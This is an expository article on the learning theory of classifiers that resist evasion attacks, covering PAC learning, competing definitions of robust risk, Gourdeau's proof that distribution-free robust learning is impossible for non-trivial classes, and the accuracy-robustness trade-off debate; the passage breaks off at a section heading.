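# Learning classifiers that resist evasion attacks: what learning theory proves about data distributions and bounded adversaries

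## Evasion attacks and the theory of learning from examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. A learning algorithm derives the classifier's rules from correctly labeled examples. An evasion attack is a change, usually a small one, that an adversary makes to an input after training so that the classifier gets it wrong. For example, a spammer might reword a message until the filter lets it through. Researchers in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data, want to know when an algorithm can produce a classifier that withstands such attacks, and how much data and computation the algorithm needs.

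An evasion attack leaves the training data clean, unlike a poisoning attack, in which an adversary tampers with the training examples to produce a worse classifier. Poisoning is a different problem with its own literature. NIST, the US standards agency, lists the two separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) deals only with evasion.

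### From spam filters to photographs

The early evasion attacks were on spam filters. Naive Bayes filters, which add up the evidence for and against spam word by word, worked well until spammers began inserting innocent words and breaking up telltale ones with punctuation. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled this as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each alteration makes the email less useful to the spammer, who still needs it to sell the product, so the adversary looks for the least damaging set of changes that gets the message through.

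Earlier work assumed that the adversary knew every parameter of the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied an attacker who sends test messages and observes which ones the filter blocks. This attacker also has a learning problem, but it is easier than the filter designer's because the attacker only needs to find one message that gets through and serves its purpose, without reconstructing the whole filter.

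Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they took photographs that a leading network of the time labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change in pixel values that would produce a chosen wrong label. They always found one, and it was hard to see. In one figure, the network labels every altered photograph an ostrich. They called such inputs "adversarial examples". On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time under random noise heavy enough to make the images hardly readable, but tailored changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of the altered images also fooled networks trained on separate data, so the fault was not specific to one training run.

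In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) independently reached similar results on handwritten digits and on malware hidden in PDF files. Their attack moves the input step by step in the direction that most lowers the classifier's score for "malicious", while capping the distance between the altered input and the original. Theorists have kept this cap on how much the adversary may change the input and call it the perturbation budget, written ρ.

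Evasion attacks still work. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 models, the newest from 2024. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the most robust of them labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks are "still nowhere near as robust as human vision".

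Even the 75.28% figure is an upper limit, because testers can't try every permitted change to an image. They run a set of known attacks instead, and a better attack may later lower the figure. A proof would also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it requires a definition of what it means to learn.

### Probably approximately correct learning

The usual definition goes back to Leslie Valiant, who proposed the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model in 1984. Inputs come from some set, and an unknown probability distribution D governs which inputs turn up and how often. A function c, the target concept, gives every input its correct label, 0 or 1. The learner does not know c, but does know a concept class C to which c belongs, for example "all linear rules". It receives m labelled examples, each an independent draw from D, and outputs a function h, the hypothesis. The error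 of h is the probability of a wrong label on a fresh draw:

err(h, c) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

An algorithm PAC (probably approximately correct) learns the class C if, for every target c in C, every distribution D, and every choice of ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis whose error is at most ε, provided the number of training examples m is large enough. "Approximately" refers to the accuracy parameter ε, and "probably" refers to the confidence parameter δ. No learner can do without δ, because a random sample may consist of the same example repeated. The guarantee is distribution-free because it holds for every D. This is less demanding than it may seem, because the learner is tested on the same D that supplied the training examples, so mistakes in regions where D has low probability add little to the error.

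An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of examples it needs. Theorists consider it reasonable if it grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the input size n, such as the number of bits (the full definition also allows for the length of the target's description). With n = 100, an algorithm that requires n² examples needs 10,000, while one that requires 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰, which is too many to collect. Even when a modest sample contains all the information a learner needs, using it may take an infeasible amount of computation.

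The definition above assumes that some function in the class labels everything correctly, which is called the realizable setting. Real labels are often noisy or follow no rule in the class. The agnostic setting allows for this by requiring only that the error of h be within ε of the lowest error achievable in the class. The results in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) are for the realizable setting.

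### The boolean hypercube and its function classes

Gourdeau and her co-authors take their inputs from the boolean hypercube {0,1}ⁿ, the set of all strings of n bits. A spam filter that records only which of n words occur in a message represents each message as such a string. The natural distance between inputs is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ, so 10110 and 10011 are at distance 2. An adversary with budget ρ may flip up to ρ bits of an input x, and the strings it can reach form the perturbation ball around x. These balls grow quickly, and with n = 100 and ρ = 3, each holds 166,751 strings.

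The theory mostly uses a few simple classes of functions on the hypercube. The examples below use five bits, and the last column shows each function's output on the input 10110.

| Class | Rule | Example | On 10110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictators | copy one bit, or its negation | x₃ | 1 |
| Monotone conjunctions | output 1 if all the chosen bits are 1 | x₁ ∧ x₃ | 1 |
| Parities | output 1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are 1 | x₁ + x₃ + x₄ is odd | 1 |
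| Decision lists | go through the tests in order and stop at the first that holds | if x₂ then 1; else if x₄ then 0; else 1 | 0 |
| Halfspaces | compare a weighted sum with a threshold | 2x₁ + x₂ − x₅ ≥ 2 | 1 |

A "monotone" rule may not use negated bits. The decision list in the table is a 1-decision list because it tests one bit at a time; a k-decision list may test a conjunction of up to k bits or negated bits at each step.

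Several of these classes contain others. The conjunction x₁ ∧ x₃ is also the decision list "if not x₁ then 0; else if not x₃ then 0; else 1" and the halfspace x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2. Any 1-decision list can be written as a halfspace by giving earlier tests much larger weights than later ones. A proof that no algorithm can learn monotone conjunctions under some set of conditions therefore also rules out learning decision lists or halfspaces under the same conditions, because both classes contain every monotone conjunction.

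### Learning a conjunction by elimination

The standard algorithm for learning monotone conjunctions starts with the most restrictive hypothesis, the conjunction of all n bits. It changes the hypothesis only when an example has label 1 but the hypothesis gives 0, and then it deletes every variable that is 0 in that example. Suppose that n = 5 and the target, unknown to the learner, is x₁ ∧ x₃.

| Example | Correct label | Output of h | Deletion | h afterwards |
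|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₅ |
| 10111 | 1 | 0 | x₂ | x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₅ |
| 01101 | 0 | 0 | none | x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₅ |
| 11110 | 1 | 0 | x₅ | x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄ |
| 11011 | 0 | 0 | none | x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄ |

The algorithm never deletes a variable that belongs to the target, because all of the target's variables equal 1 in any example with label 1. So h always contains every target variable and possibly some extra ones, and its only possible error is to output 0 when the correct label is 1. Here the extra variable is x₄, so h is wrong on strings with x₁ = x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0, which make up one eighth of the hypercube.

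How many examples does it take to get rid of the leftovers that matter? Consider one particular hypothesis with error above ε. The probability that it agrees with all m examples is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). There are 2ⁿ monotone conjunctions, counting the empty one, so the probability that any bad hypothesis survives is at most 2ⁿ · e^(−εm). This is no more than δ once

m ≥ (1/ε)(n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

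For 100 bits, 99% accuracy and 99% confidence, about 7,400 examples are enough for any D. The same reasoning works for any finite class, with the logarithm of the number of functions in place of n ln 2.

The bound limits the total probability of the strings on which h is wrong, but not how many other strings lie close to them. In the worked example, h errs on one eighth of all strings, but an adversary who may flip a single bit can reach an error from half of all strings. For example, h labels 10111 correctly, but flipping x₄ gives 10101, which h labels 0 and the target labels 1. A learner who could choose its own questions, rather than wait for a random example to reveal the error, would have caught it at once. As Lowd and Meek pointed out, anyone who holds one string with label 1 can flip its bits one at a time, ask for the label each time, and recover the conjunction exactly after n questions.

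### What governs ordinary learning

Counting functions doesn't work for infinite classes, such as halfspaces on points with real coordinates, so learning theory uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead. This is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three points (not all on one line) in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in every way. For example, if the points are the corners of a square and opposite corners have the same label, no line separates the labels. So the VC dimension of halfspaces is 3 in the plane and n + 1 in n dimensions.

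The VC dimension d of a class determines, up to a factor of log(1/ε), how many examples ordinary PAC learning needs. Every algorithm needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the worst case, and any algorithm that outputs a function from the class that agrees with its whole sample succeeds with on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. Every class in the table has VC dimension at most n + 1, and for k-decision lists it is still polynomial in n when k is fixed. All of them are therefore learnable in the ordinary sense from a reasonable number of examples under every distribution.

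Learning can still require too much computation, and whether it does may depend on the form of the answer. A proper learner must output a member of the concept class, while an improper learner may output any function. Gourdeau illustrates the difference with formulas that join three conjunctions by "or", such as (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄. No proper learner can learn this class in polynomial time unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for a huge range of problems that almost everyone believes to be hard. But the same formula can be rewritten as (x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄), a conjunction of short clauses. The number of possible clauses with at most three literals grows only as n³, so an improper learner can treat each clause as a single variable, run the elimination algorithm on these variables and finish in polynomial time.

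Gourdeau and colleagues keep Valiant's definition but replace the ordinary error with a robust error, which is the probability that a random input has a string in its perturbation ball on which h is wrong. Robust error has two competing definitions, which differ on what counts as wrong. The learner must use only a polynomial number of examples, but its running time is unlimited and improper learning is allowed. Even under these lenient conditions, robust learning cannot be guaranteed for every distribution, even for dictators and an adversary who can change only one bit. The two remaining questions, which head the group's conference poster, are what one must assume about the distribution for efficient robust learning to be possible, and how much power the adversary can then have.

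## Two definitions of robust error

Suppose an adversary changes an input x into a nearby string z, and the classifier outputs h(z). Whether the attack has worked depends on whether h(z) is compared with c(z), the correct label of the altered string, or c(x), the correct label of the original. These labels are the same after a barely visible change to a photograph, but they differ if a spammer rewrites a message so thoroughly that it is no longer spam.

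Comparing h(z) with c(z) gives the exact-in-the-ball risk:

Pr[there is a z in B_ρ(x) with h(z) ≠ c(z)].

Comparing it with c(x) gives the constant-in-the-ball risk:

Pr[there is a z in B_ρ(x) with h(z) ≠ c(x)].

In both formulas, x is drawn at random from D, and B_ρ(x) is the perturbation ball around x. When ρ = 0, both risks equal the ordinary error. The exact-in-the-ball risk is zero only if h matches c throughout the ball around almost every input. The constant-in-the-ball risk is zero only if h is constant on each of these balls and correct at its center.

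The same definitions have several other names. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call the exact version "error-region" risk, because the adversary tries to push the input into the region where h errs. They call the constant version "corrupted-instance" risk (other researchers write "corrupted input"), because the classifier sees only a corrupted input and has to recover the original's label. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, use "true label loss" and "stability loss". Another definition, "prediction-change", compares h(z) with h(x) and ignores the correct labels, so a classifier that always outputs 0 counts as perfectly robust.

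### A conjunction of three variables

Let the target be c = x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃, let all strings be equally likely, and let the adversary flip one bit. Only the first three bits matter:

| Zeros among x₁, x₂, x₃ | Share of all strings | Correct label | Correct labels within one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 or 3 | 4/8 | 0 | 0 only |

Under the constant definition, the target itself has four times the risk of the classifier that always outputs 0. The target fails wherever the adversary can reach both labels, so its risk is 1/8 + 3/8 = 1/2. The always-0 classifier fails only where the original label is 1, so its risk is 1/8.

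Under the exact definition the order is reversed. The target never disagrees with itself, so its risk is 0. The always-0 classifier fails wherever the adversary can reach a string with label 1, which is half the time. The gap widens as the budget grows:

| Flips allowed | Constant: target | Constant: always 0 | Exact: target | Exact: always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
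| 2 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 7/8 |
| 3 or more | 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |

Once ρ reaches n, every ball is the whole hypercube. A learner that minimizes the constant-in-the-ball risk will then output a constant function, while one that minimizes the exact-in-the-ball risk has to find c exactly, because a single disagreement anywhere gives a risk of 1.

Gourdeau proves that, under the constant definition with a budget of one and uniform data, the classifier that always answers 0 has lower robust risk than the target itself whenever the target is a non-empty monotone conjunction. If the conjunction has k variables, the target's robust risk is (k + 1)/2ᵏ and the always-0 classifier's is 1/2ᵏ.

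Parities are a more extreme case. Flipping any one of the chosen bits changes whether the number of ones is odd or even, so every string is one flip away from a string with the other label. If the adversary can flip at least one bit, a non-empty parity therefore has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1 against itself under any distribution. Under the uniform distribution, either constant classifier does better, with a risk of 1/2.

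### When the two risks agree

Neither risk is an upper bound on the other. If the classifier and the target are the same parity function, the constant-in-the-ball risk is 1 and the exact-in-the-ball risk is 0. The opposite happens when the target is x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃, all the data begin with 110, and the classifier always outputs 0. Every correct label in the data is 0, so the constant-in-the-ball risk is 0. But flipping the third bit always gives a string whose correct label is 1, so the exact-in-the-ball risk is 1.

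The two definitions can differ on an input x only if the ball around x contains strings with both labels. So the two risks differ by at most the probability of drawing such an x, which is the constant-in-the-ball risk of the target against itself. If that probability is zero, the risks are equal for every hypothesis. Diochnos and colleagues call this condition "truth proximity". It means that the boundary between the labels is more than ρ away from all the data.

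It isn't enough for the examples of the two classes to be far apart. In the 110 case the data contain only one class, and the risks are still 0 and 1, because c changes its value at points the adversary can reach from the data. Whether real data have the necessary margin depends on the task. Gourdeau's examples are photographs of boats and dogs, which are well separated, and handwritten digits, where a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8.

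### What the learner has to know

The constant-in-the-ball risk is much easier to measure. Each training example comes with its correct label c(x), and the learner can compare the output of h on the surrounding strings with that one label. To measure the exact-in-the-ball risk, the learner also needs the correct labels of the surrounding strings, which are mostly not in the sample. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that on continuous inputs the ball contains infinitely many points, so it is unclear how to compute either risk without further assumptions.

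A learner can have a low exact-in-the-ball risk even if it can't measure that risk. In Gourdeau's guarantees for learning from random examples, the proof shows that the output is robust, so the algorithm never has to check.

Only the exact version needs a target concept, a function c that gives the right answer on every string, including strings that never occur in the data. The constant version needs just labelled examples (x, y), with y in place of c(x), so it also applies to noisy labels and the agnostic setting.

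Most researchers use the constant version. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, finds it more convenient because the true class of an input outside the training set is usually unavailable. Liu also warns that authors often confuse the definitions and make claims that only seem to contradict each other.

### Fidelity to the truth or stability of the output

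The argument for the exact definition is that an attack should only count if it causes a mistake. A hypothesis can make mistakes even when its output is hard to change, as the elimination algorithm for conjunctions shows. Suppose that n = 100, the target is again x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃, and the algorithm has not yet deleted anything, so h outputs 1 only if all 100 bits are 1. This poor hypothesis looks robust under formulas that Diochnos and colleagues prove for the uniform distribution. Changing its output takes about 50 flips on average, and with a budget of four flips, its constant-in-the-ball risk is still almost exactly 1/8, the same as its ordinary error. Yet four flips are enough to reach an error from any string, by setting the three target bits to 1 and making sure that some other bit is 0, so the exact-in-the-ball risk is 1.

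*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in neural networks. The researchers examined a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of test images after any alteration that changed no pixel value by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered images within this limit to look like different digits, and asked people what they saw. The classifier's labels matched people's on 60% of the images altered by an automated method and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee was valid, but it ensured only that the classifier's label would stay the same, even when a 3 had been altered to look like a 5.

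The constant definition is partly a practical choice, but it is also the right one for some tasks. If somebody smudges a house number on an envelope, the post office needs the number the sender wrote, even if the smudged digit now looks like another. The exact definition also requires a true class, which some inputs don't have, such as an image halfway between a 3 and an 8.

Some recent theory measures stability and accuracy separately. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) defines the "boundary volume" of a classifier as the probability that a random input lies within a given distance of a point where the output changes. This is the prediction-change risk under another name, and the paper sets a separate target for the ordinary error. The constant-in-the-ball risk is at most the sum of the two. A constant classifier has a boundary volume of zero, but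 readers are unlikely to mistake it for a good one when its error is reported alongside. The two figures still don't show whether the output changes in the right places.

### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and robustness?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that for some data, no classifier can be both very accurate and robust in the constant-in-the-ball sense. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time. Each of the other d features is weak and follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

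With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all the weak features has the same sign as y more than 99% of the time. An adversary that can shift each feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the average then has the same sign as y less than 1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

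They prove that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ on these data. At 99% ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%. The attack makes a typical example look just like a rare example of the other class, one whose strong feature is misleading. A very accurate classifier has to get most of those rare examples right by relying on the weak features, so it gets most of the attacked examples wrong. More data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution.

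Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argue that such trade-offs come from how robust error is defined. In this example, the shift makes the opposite label more probable, so the best possible classifier should change its answer. The paper compares the classifier h with a reference classifier g, such as human vision, and calls a change adversarial only if h agrees with g on the original input, g gives the altered input the same label as the original, and h does not. Suppose g is Bayes optimal, meaning that it gives every input its most probable label. The trade-off then disappears, because minimizing any weighted sum of ordinary error and this new adversarial risk over all possible classifiers leads to a Bayes optimal classifier.

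Whether the conflict remains depends on who supplies the reference. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that people may ignore features like the weak ones. If the reference is a person who looks only at the strong feature, the shift counts as an attack and the conflict returns. Suggala and colleagues accept that a trade-off is possible when the reference is not Bayes optimal. They also show that ordinary training is still not safe under the new definition. In one of their constructions, a linear classifier comes within two percentage points of the lowest possible error but has an adversarial risk of at least 95%.

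Like the exact-in-the-ball risk, their definition requires the learner to have the reference labels of altered inputs, which is a problem in practice. They left for future work the design of algorithms that use such a reference or an approximation to it. The definition also excludes the failures that Tramèr and colleagues found, because it does not count a change as adversarial if it makes a 3 look like a 5 to people, even if the classifier still reports a 3.

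### A budget that varies from place to place

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, see the fixed budget as the problem. In their example, four data points lie in the plane. The two on the left have different labels and are 0.2 apart, so no classifier can be robust there beyond a distance of 0.1. The two on the right are 1.1 apart. A uniform budget of 0.1 suits the left pair but lets a learner put the boundary needlessly close to a point on the right, while a larger budget can't be met on the left. They also construct data for which raising the budget slightly above a safe level makes the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs.

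They propose that h should be constant around each input as far out as a Bayes optimal classifier is. That classifier then has no robust error beyond its ordinary error. A learner can't compute this loss from a sample, because the Bayes optimal classifier is unknown. They instead give each training example a ball whose radius is at most half the distance to the nearest example with a different label, so balls with different labels never overlap. They prove that a nearest-neighbor classifier trained on points from these balls still reaches any desired accuracy if the labels are noise-free, although the number of examples in their bound grows faster than exponentially with the dimension.

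Both proposals rank the target first in the three-variable example. If we add ordinary error to the risk of Suggala and colleagues, the target gets 0 and the always-0 classifier gets 1/8. Extending the adaptive loss to bit strings gives the same values. The exact definition gives the always-0 classifier 1/2, because it also counts the strings that an adversary can move across the true boundary.

Varying the budget has since become a practical training method. *Robust Alignment* (2026) defines separate risks for training images near the classifier's boundary, images further away and images it misclassifies. Images away from the boundary get full-sized perturbations, and an adjustable factor allows smaller ones for the other two groups. This method needs no labels beyond those in the training set, but it relies on the boundary of the classifier being trained, which may be in the wrong place.

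Gourdeau writes that the choice of risk should depend on the learning problem, and uses the exact-in-the-ball risk because it is much less well understood. The choice also determines whether a learner can succeed under every data distribution.

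## Why no guarantee covers every data distribution

The ordinary PAC guarantee holds for every data distribution. In 2019, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that almost no concept class has such a guarantee when exact-in-the-ball risk replaces ordinary error. An algorithm can robustly learn a class from a polynomial number of examples under every distribution if and only if the class is "trivial". This holds even if the adversary can flip only one bit, and a larger budget never makes learning easier.

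A class is trivial if, for each input size n, it contains at most two functions, and these differ on every string. Any function and its negation form a trivial class, as the constants 0 and 1 do. A learner can therefore identify the target in a trivial class from one labelled example. None of the classes introduced earlier, from dictators to halfspaces, is trivial.

### Two dictators that look the same

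In the simplest case of the proof, the target is one of two dictator functions, either c₁, which copies the first input bit, or c₂, which copies the second. Under the distribution D, the first two bits are always equal (both 0 or both 1, with equal probability), and the other bits are fair coin flips. The adversary may flip one bit.

Every training example begins with 00 or 11. Both targets label examples beginning with 00 as 0 and those beginning with 11 as 1, so the learner sees the same labelled sample whichever target is true. It therefore has to choose its hypothesis h without knowing the target, no matter how many examples or how much computing power it has.

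The adversary can flip either of the first two bits of any input to get a string that begins with 01 or 10, on which c₁ and c₂ disagree. If the learner outputs one dictator and the target is the other, the robust risk is therefore 1.

Could the learner hedge by choosing something in between? Here are four hypotheses that make no errors at all on unaltered data:

| Hypothesis h | Ordinary error | Robust risk if the target is x₁ | Robust risk if the target is x₂ |
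|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ ∧ x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ when x₃ = 0, x₂ when x₃ = 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two robust risks add up to at least 1 in every row. This is true of every possible hypothesis, because exact-in-the-ball risk obeys a triangle inequality:

R(c₁, c₂) ≤ R(h, c₁) + R(h, c₂).

If an input x counts towards the left-hand side, then c₁ and c₂ disagree on some string z in the ball around x. There are only two labels, so h(z) must differ from c₁(z) or c₂(z), and x therefore also counts towards at least one of the risks on the right. Adding up the probabilities of all such inputs proves the inequality.

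Suppose a fair coin decides which dictator is the target. The learner's expected robust risk is the average of R(h, c₁) and R(h, c₂), which is at least R(c₁, c₂)/2 = 1/2. So for at least one of the two targets, the expected risk is 1/2 or more. No learner can therefore meet the PAC guarantee with ε = δ = 0.1, because that would require a risk of at most 0.1 with probability at least 0.9, and so an expected risk of at most 0.2, for both targets.

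Ordinary learning of dictators is easy by comparison. There are 200 dictators on 100 bits, counting negations, and about 990 examples are enough for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence under any distribution. On the distribution above, x₁ and x₂ have zero ordinary error and every other dictator is wrong at least half the time, so a proper learner that gets its ordinary error below 1/3 must output x₁ or x₂.

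### How a rare mistake becomes a certain one

Ordinary error is the probability of drawing a string from the error region, where h and c disagree. Robust risk is the probability of drawing a string from the region's ρ-expansion, which contains all strings within ρ flips of the region. When the learner outputs x₂ and the target is x₁, the error region consists of the strings that begin with 01 or 10. This region has probability 0, but every string is within one flip of it, so its expansion is the whole hypercube, which has probability 1.

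Mistakes on rare strings matter little for ordinary error, but an adversary can move test inputs to strings that D seldom or never produces.

### The proof for every non-trivial class

The general proof starts with two functions in the class that agree on one string and disagree on another. If the class has exactly two functions, they form such a pair by the definition of non-trivial. If it has more, any function in the class has at most one negation among the others, so at least one other function agrees with it on some string and disagrees with it on another.

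Next, we turn a string on which c₁ and c₂ agree into one on which they disagree, changing one bit at a time. At some step, the functions go from agreeing to disagreeing. Let z be the string just before that step, so the functions agree on z, but flipping one particular bit of z makes them disagree.

A distribution that always produces z is enough to defeat the learner. Every example is a copy of z with the same label, and the rest of the dictator argument applies unchanged. Gourdeau points out that even an infinite sample doesn't help in cases like this.

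But a critic could object that such a distribution tests the learner on strings that never occur, so the published proof uses one that gives every string a positive probability. A bit is relevant if flipping it can change the output of c₁ or c₂. Each relevant bit independently takes the value it has in z with probability 1 − η, and all other bits are fair coin flips. Here η is positive but shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n, as 2⁻ⁿ does.

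Suppose that there are k relevant bits and the learner draws m examples. The probability that every example matches z on every relevant bit is

(1 − η)^(mk) ≥ 1 − mkη.

Since k is at most n and m is polynomial in n, this approaches 1 as n grows, and the learner usually gets no information about which function is the target. A random test input also matches z on the relevant bits with probability (1 − η)ᵏ, and one flip then separates the functions. The triangle inequality gives an expected robust risk of at least

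½ · (1 − η)^(mk) · (1 − η)ᵏ,

which approaches 1/2.

For the two dictators, suppose z begins with 11 and η is one in a billion. The chance that any of a million examples has a 0 in its first two bits is at most 0.2%. A learner with several billion examples would probably find out which dictator is the target, so the obstacle here is the amount of data. No polynomial number of examples is enough for all n, because η shrinks too fast as n grows. Gourdeau and her co-authors add that a similar argument works for continuous inputs.

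### What the proof depends on

The argument fails if the learner can choose strings and ask for their labels, as well as receive random examples. It could then tell the two dictators apart by asking for the correct label of one string that begins with 10. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, show that a suitable type of question about the points near training examples makes distribution-free robust learning possible for many classes.

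The argument also requires a definition of risk that depends on the correct labels of points away from the data. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the learner's answers must match the labels of the original inputs. Both dictators give those inputs the same labels, so it doesn't matter which one is the target. Some algorithms for that definition copy each training example's label to every point in the ball around it, but Gourdeau and colleagues note that this technique does not carry over to the exact definition. In the dictator example, it would copy the label 1 from 110 to 100, which is wrong if the target is x₂.

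Finally, D must be allowed to make some strings far rarer than their neighbors. If D is log-Lipschitz, meaning that flipping one bit of a string never changes its probability by more than a factor of α, the first two bits differ with probability at least 1/(1 + α). If α = 9, this is at least 10%, and a sample of 44 examples has a better than 99% chance of including one that distinguishes the two dictators. In the version of the proof with η equal to one in a billion, flipping one bit can change a string's probability by a factor of about a billion.

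### Are these distributions too artificial to matter?

An anonymous reviewer of the 2019 paper by Gourdeau and colleagues complained that the practical impact of its impossibility results was unclear. Gourdeau partly concedes this in her thesis, calling the distribution in the proof "quite unnatural". She also acknowledges that when one feature duplicates another, an input on which the two differ may not be a meaningful instance of the problem, and it may be unfair to expect an algorithm to do well on it. For example, a medical record that lists a patient's height in both centimeters and inches does not describe any possible patient if the two heights conflict.

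Real data can raise the same difficulty. In 1992, Baum and Lang let a learning algorithm choose images of handwritten characters for people to label, and the images often looked meaningless to the people labeling them. Chowdhury and Urner observe that when the data occupy only part of the input space, the data distribution does not determine a unique best classifier on the rest. In the dictator example, x₁ and x₂ both classify the data perfectly, and one of them is wrong on the input 100 only because the exact definition assumes a target concept.

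One response is to stop counting meaningless inputs as attacks. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) counts a change as adversarial only if the altered input stays within the domain of the problem, keeps its correct label and is misclassified. In the example of the two dictators, the domain condition alone makes the learner's task easy. The domain contains only strings whose first two bits are equal, so flipping one of those bits is no longer a valid attack.

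Requiring the correct label to stay the same doesn't help the learner. Whatever h outputs on 100, an adversary can exploit it under one of the two targets. If h outputs 0 and the target is x₁, the adversary can start from 110, whose correct label is 1, and flip the second bit to get 100. The correct label is still 1, so h is wrong. If h outputs 1 and the target is x₂, the adversary can start from 000, whose correct label is 0, and flip the first bit to get 100. The correct label is still 0, so h is wrong. Checking all the cases gives an expected risk of at least 1/2, as before.

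Another response is to let the learner decline to answer. Balcan and colleagues study learners that guarantee a prediction only when they can be sure it is correct. They prove that when the goal is to predict the true label of an altered input, the best possible learner gives a guarantee exactly where all the functions in the class that fit the sample agree. Once the sample has ruled out every function except x₁ and x₂, this learner answers on strings that begin with 00 or 11 and abstains on the rest. It makes no false guarantees under any distribution, but an adversary can make it abstain on any input by flipping one bit.

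Some such inputs are meaningful, though. Suppose the words "free" and "prize" always appear together in the emails used to train a spam filter. A message with only one of them is still readable, it is either spam or legitimate, and a spammer could easily send it. Classifying it correctly depends on which of the two words matters, and the training data cannot show that. The proof's exact duplicates and billion-to-one odds are extreme, but features that nearly always occur together are common.

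Theorists can also rule out the hard distributions by assumption. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) do this by requiring the data distribution to be log-Lipschitz, which means that probability does not change sharply between similar inputs. They argue that this assumption is very natural. It is weaker than the usual assumption that all features are independent and none is extremely rare or common. It allows features to be correlated, but not to duplicate one another.

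Gourdeau's main reply to the charge of artificiality is that robust learning can also require many examples on natural distributions. Even when all strings are equally likely, the number of examples needed to learn monotone conjunctions robustly grows exponentially with the adversary's budget. That number becomes prohibitive only when the adversary can flip many bits, so the result does not show that a single flip makes robust learning infeasible on natural data.

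## What can be learned under any distribution when labels must stay constant

Under the constant-in-the-ball risk, the learner should output a training input's label throughout the ball around that input. If the learner knows which changes the adversary can make, it can therefore treat each example as a whole ball of examples with the same label. Distribution-free robust learning then becomes possible for every class of finite VC dimension, although it is impossible under the exact risk for all but trivial classes.

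Where balls with different labels overlap, inflation gives the same point conflicting labels. The guarantees therefore come in two versions. The realizable version assumes that some function in the class has zero robust risk, while the agnostic version only requires the learner to come within ε of the lowest robust risk in the class.

The agnostic guarantee can be trivial. Dictators, like other parities, have a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1 as soon as the adversary can flip one bit, so any output does at least as well as the best dictator. The guarantees are more demanding when the data lie far from the boundary. Suppose that the target outputs 1 if at least 50 of 100 bits are 1, the data contain only strings with at most 40 ones or at least 60, and the adversary can flip five bits. The target then has a constant-in-the-ball risk of zero, so the learner's risk must be close to zero.

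Most of the theorems below allow an arbitrary set of replacements for each input, called its perturbation set, which need not be a ball.

### Corrupted hypotheses

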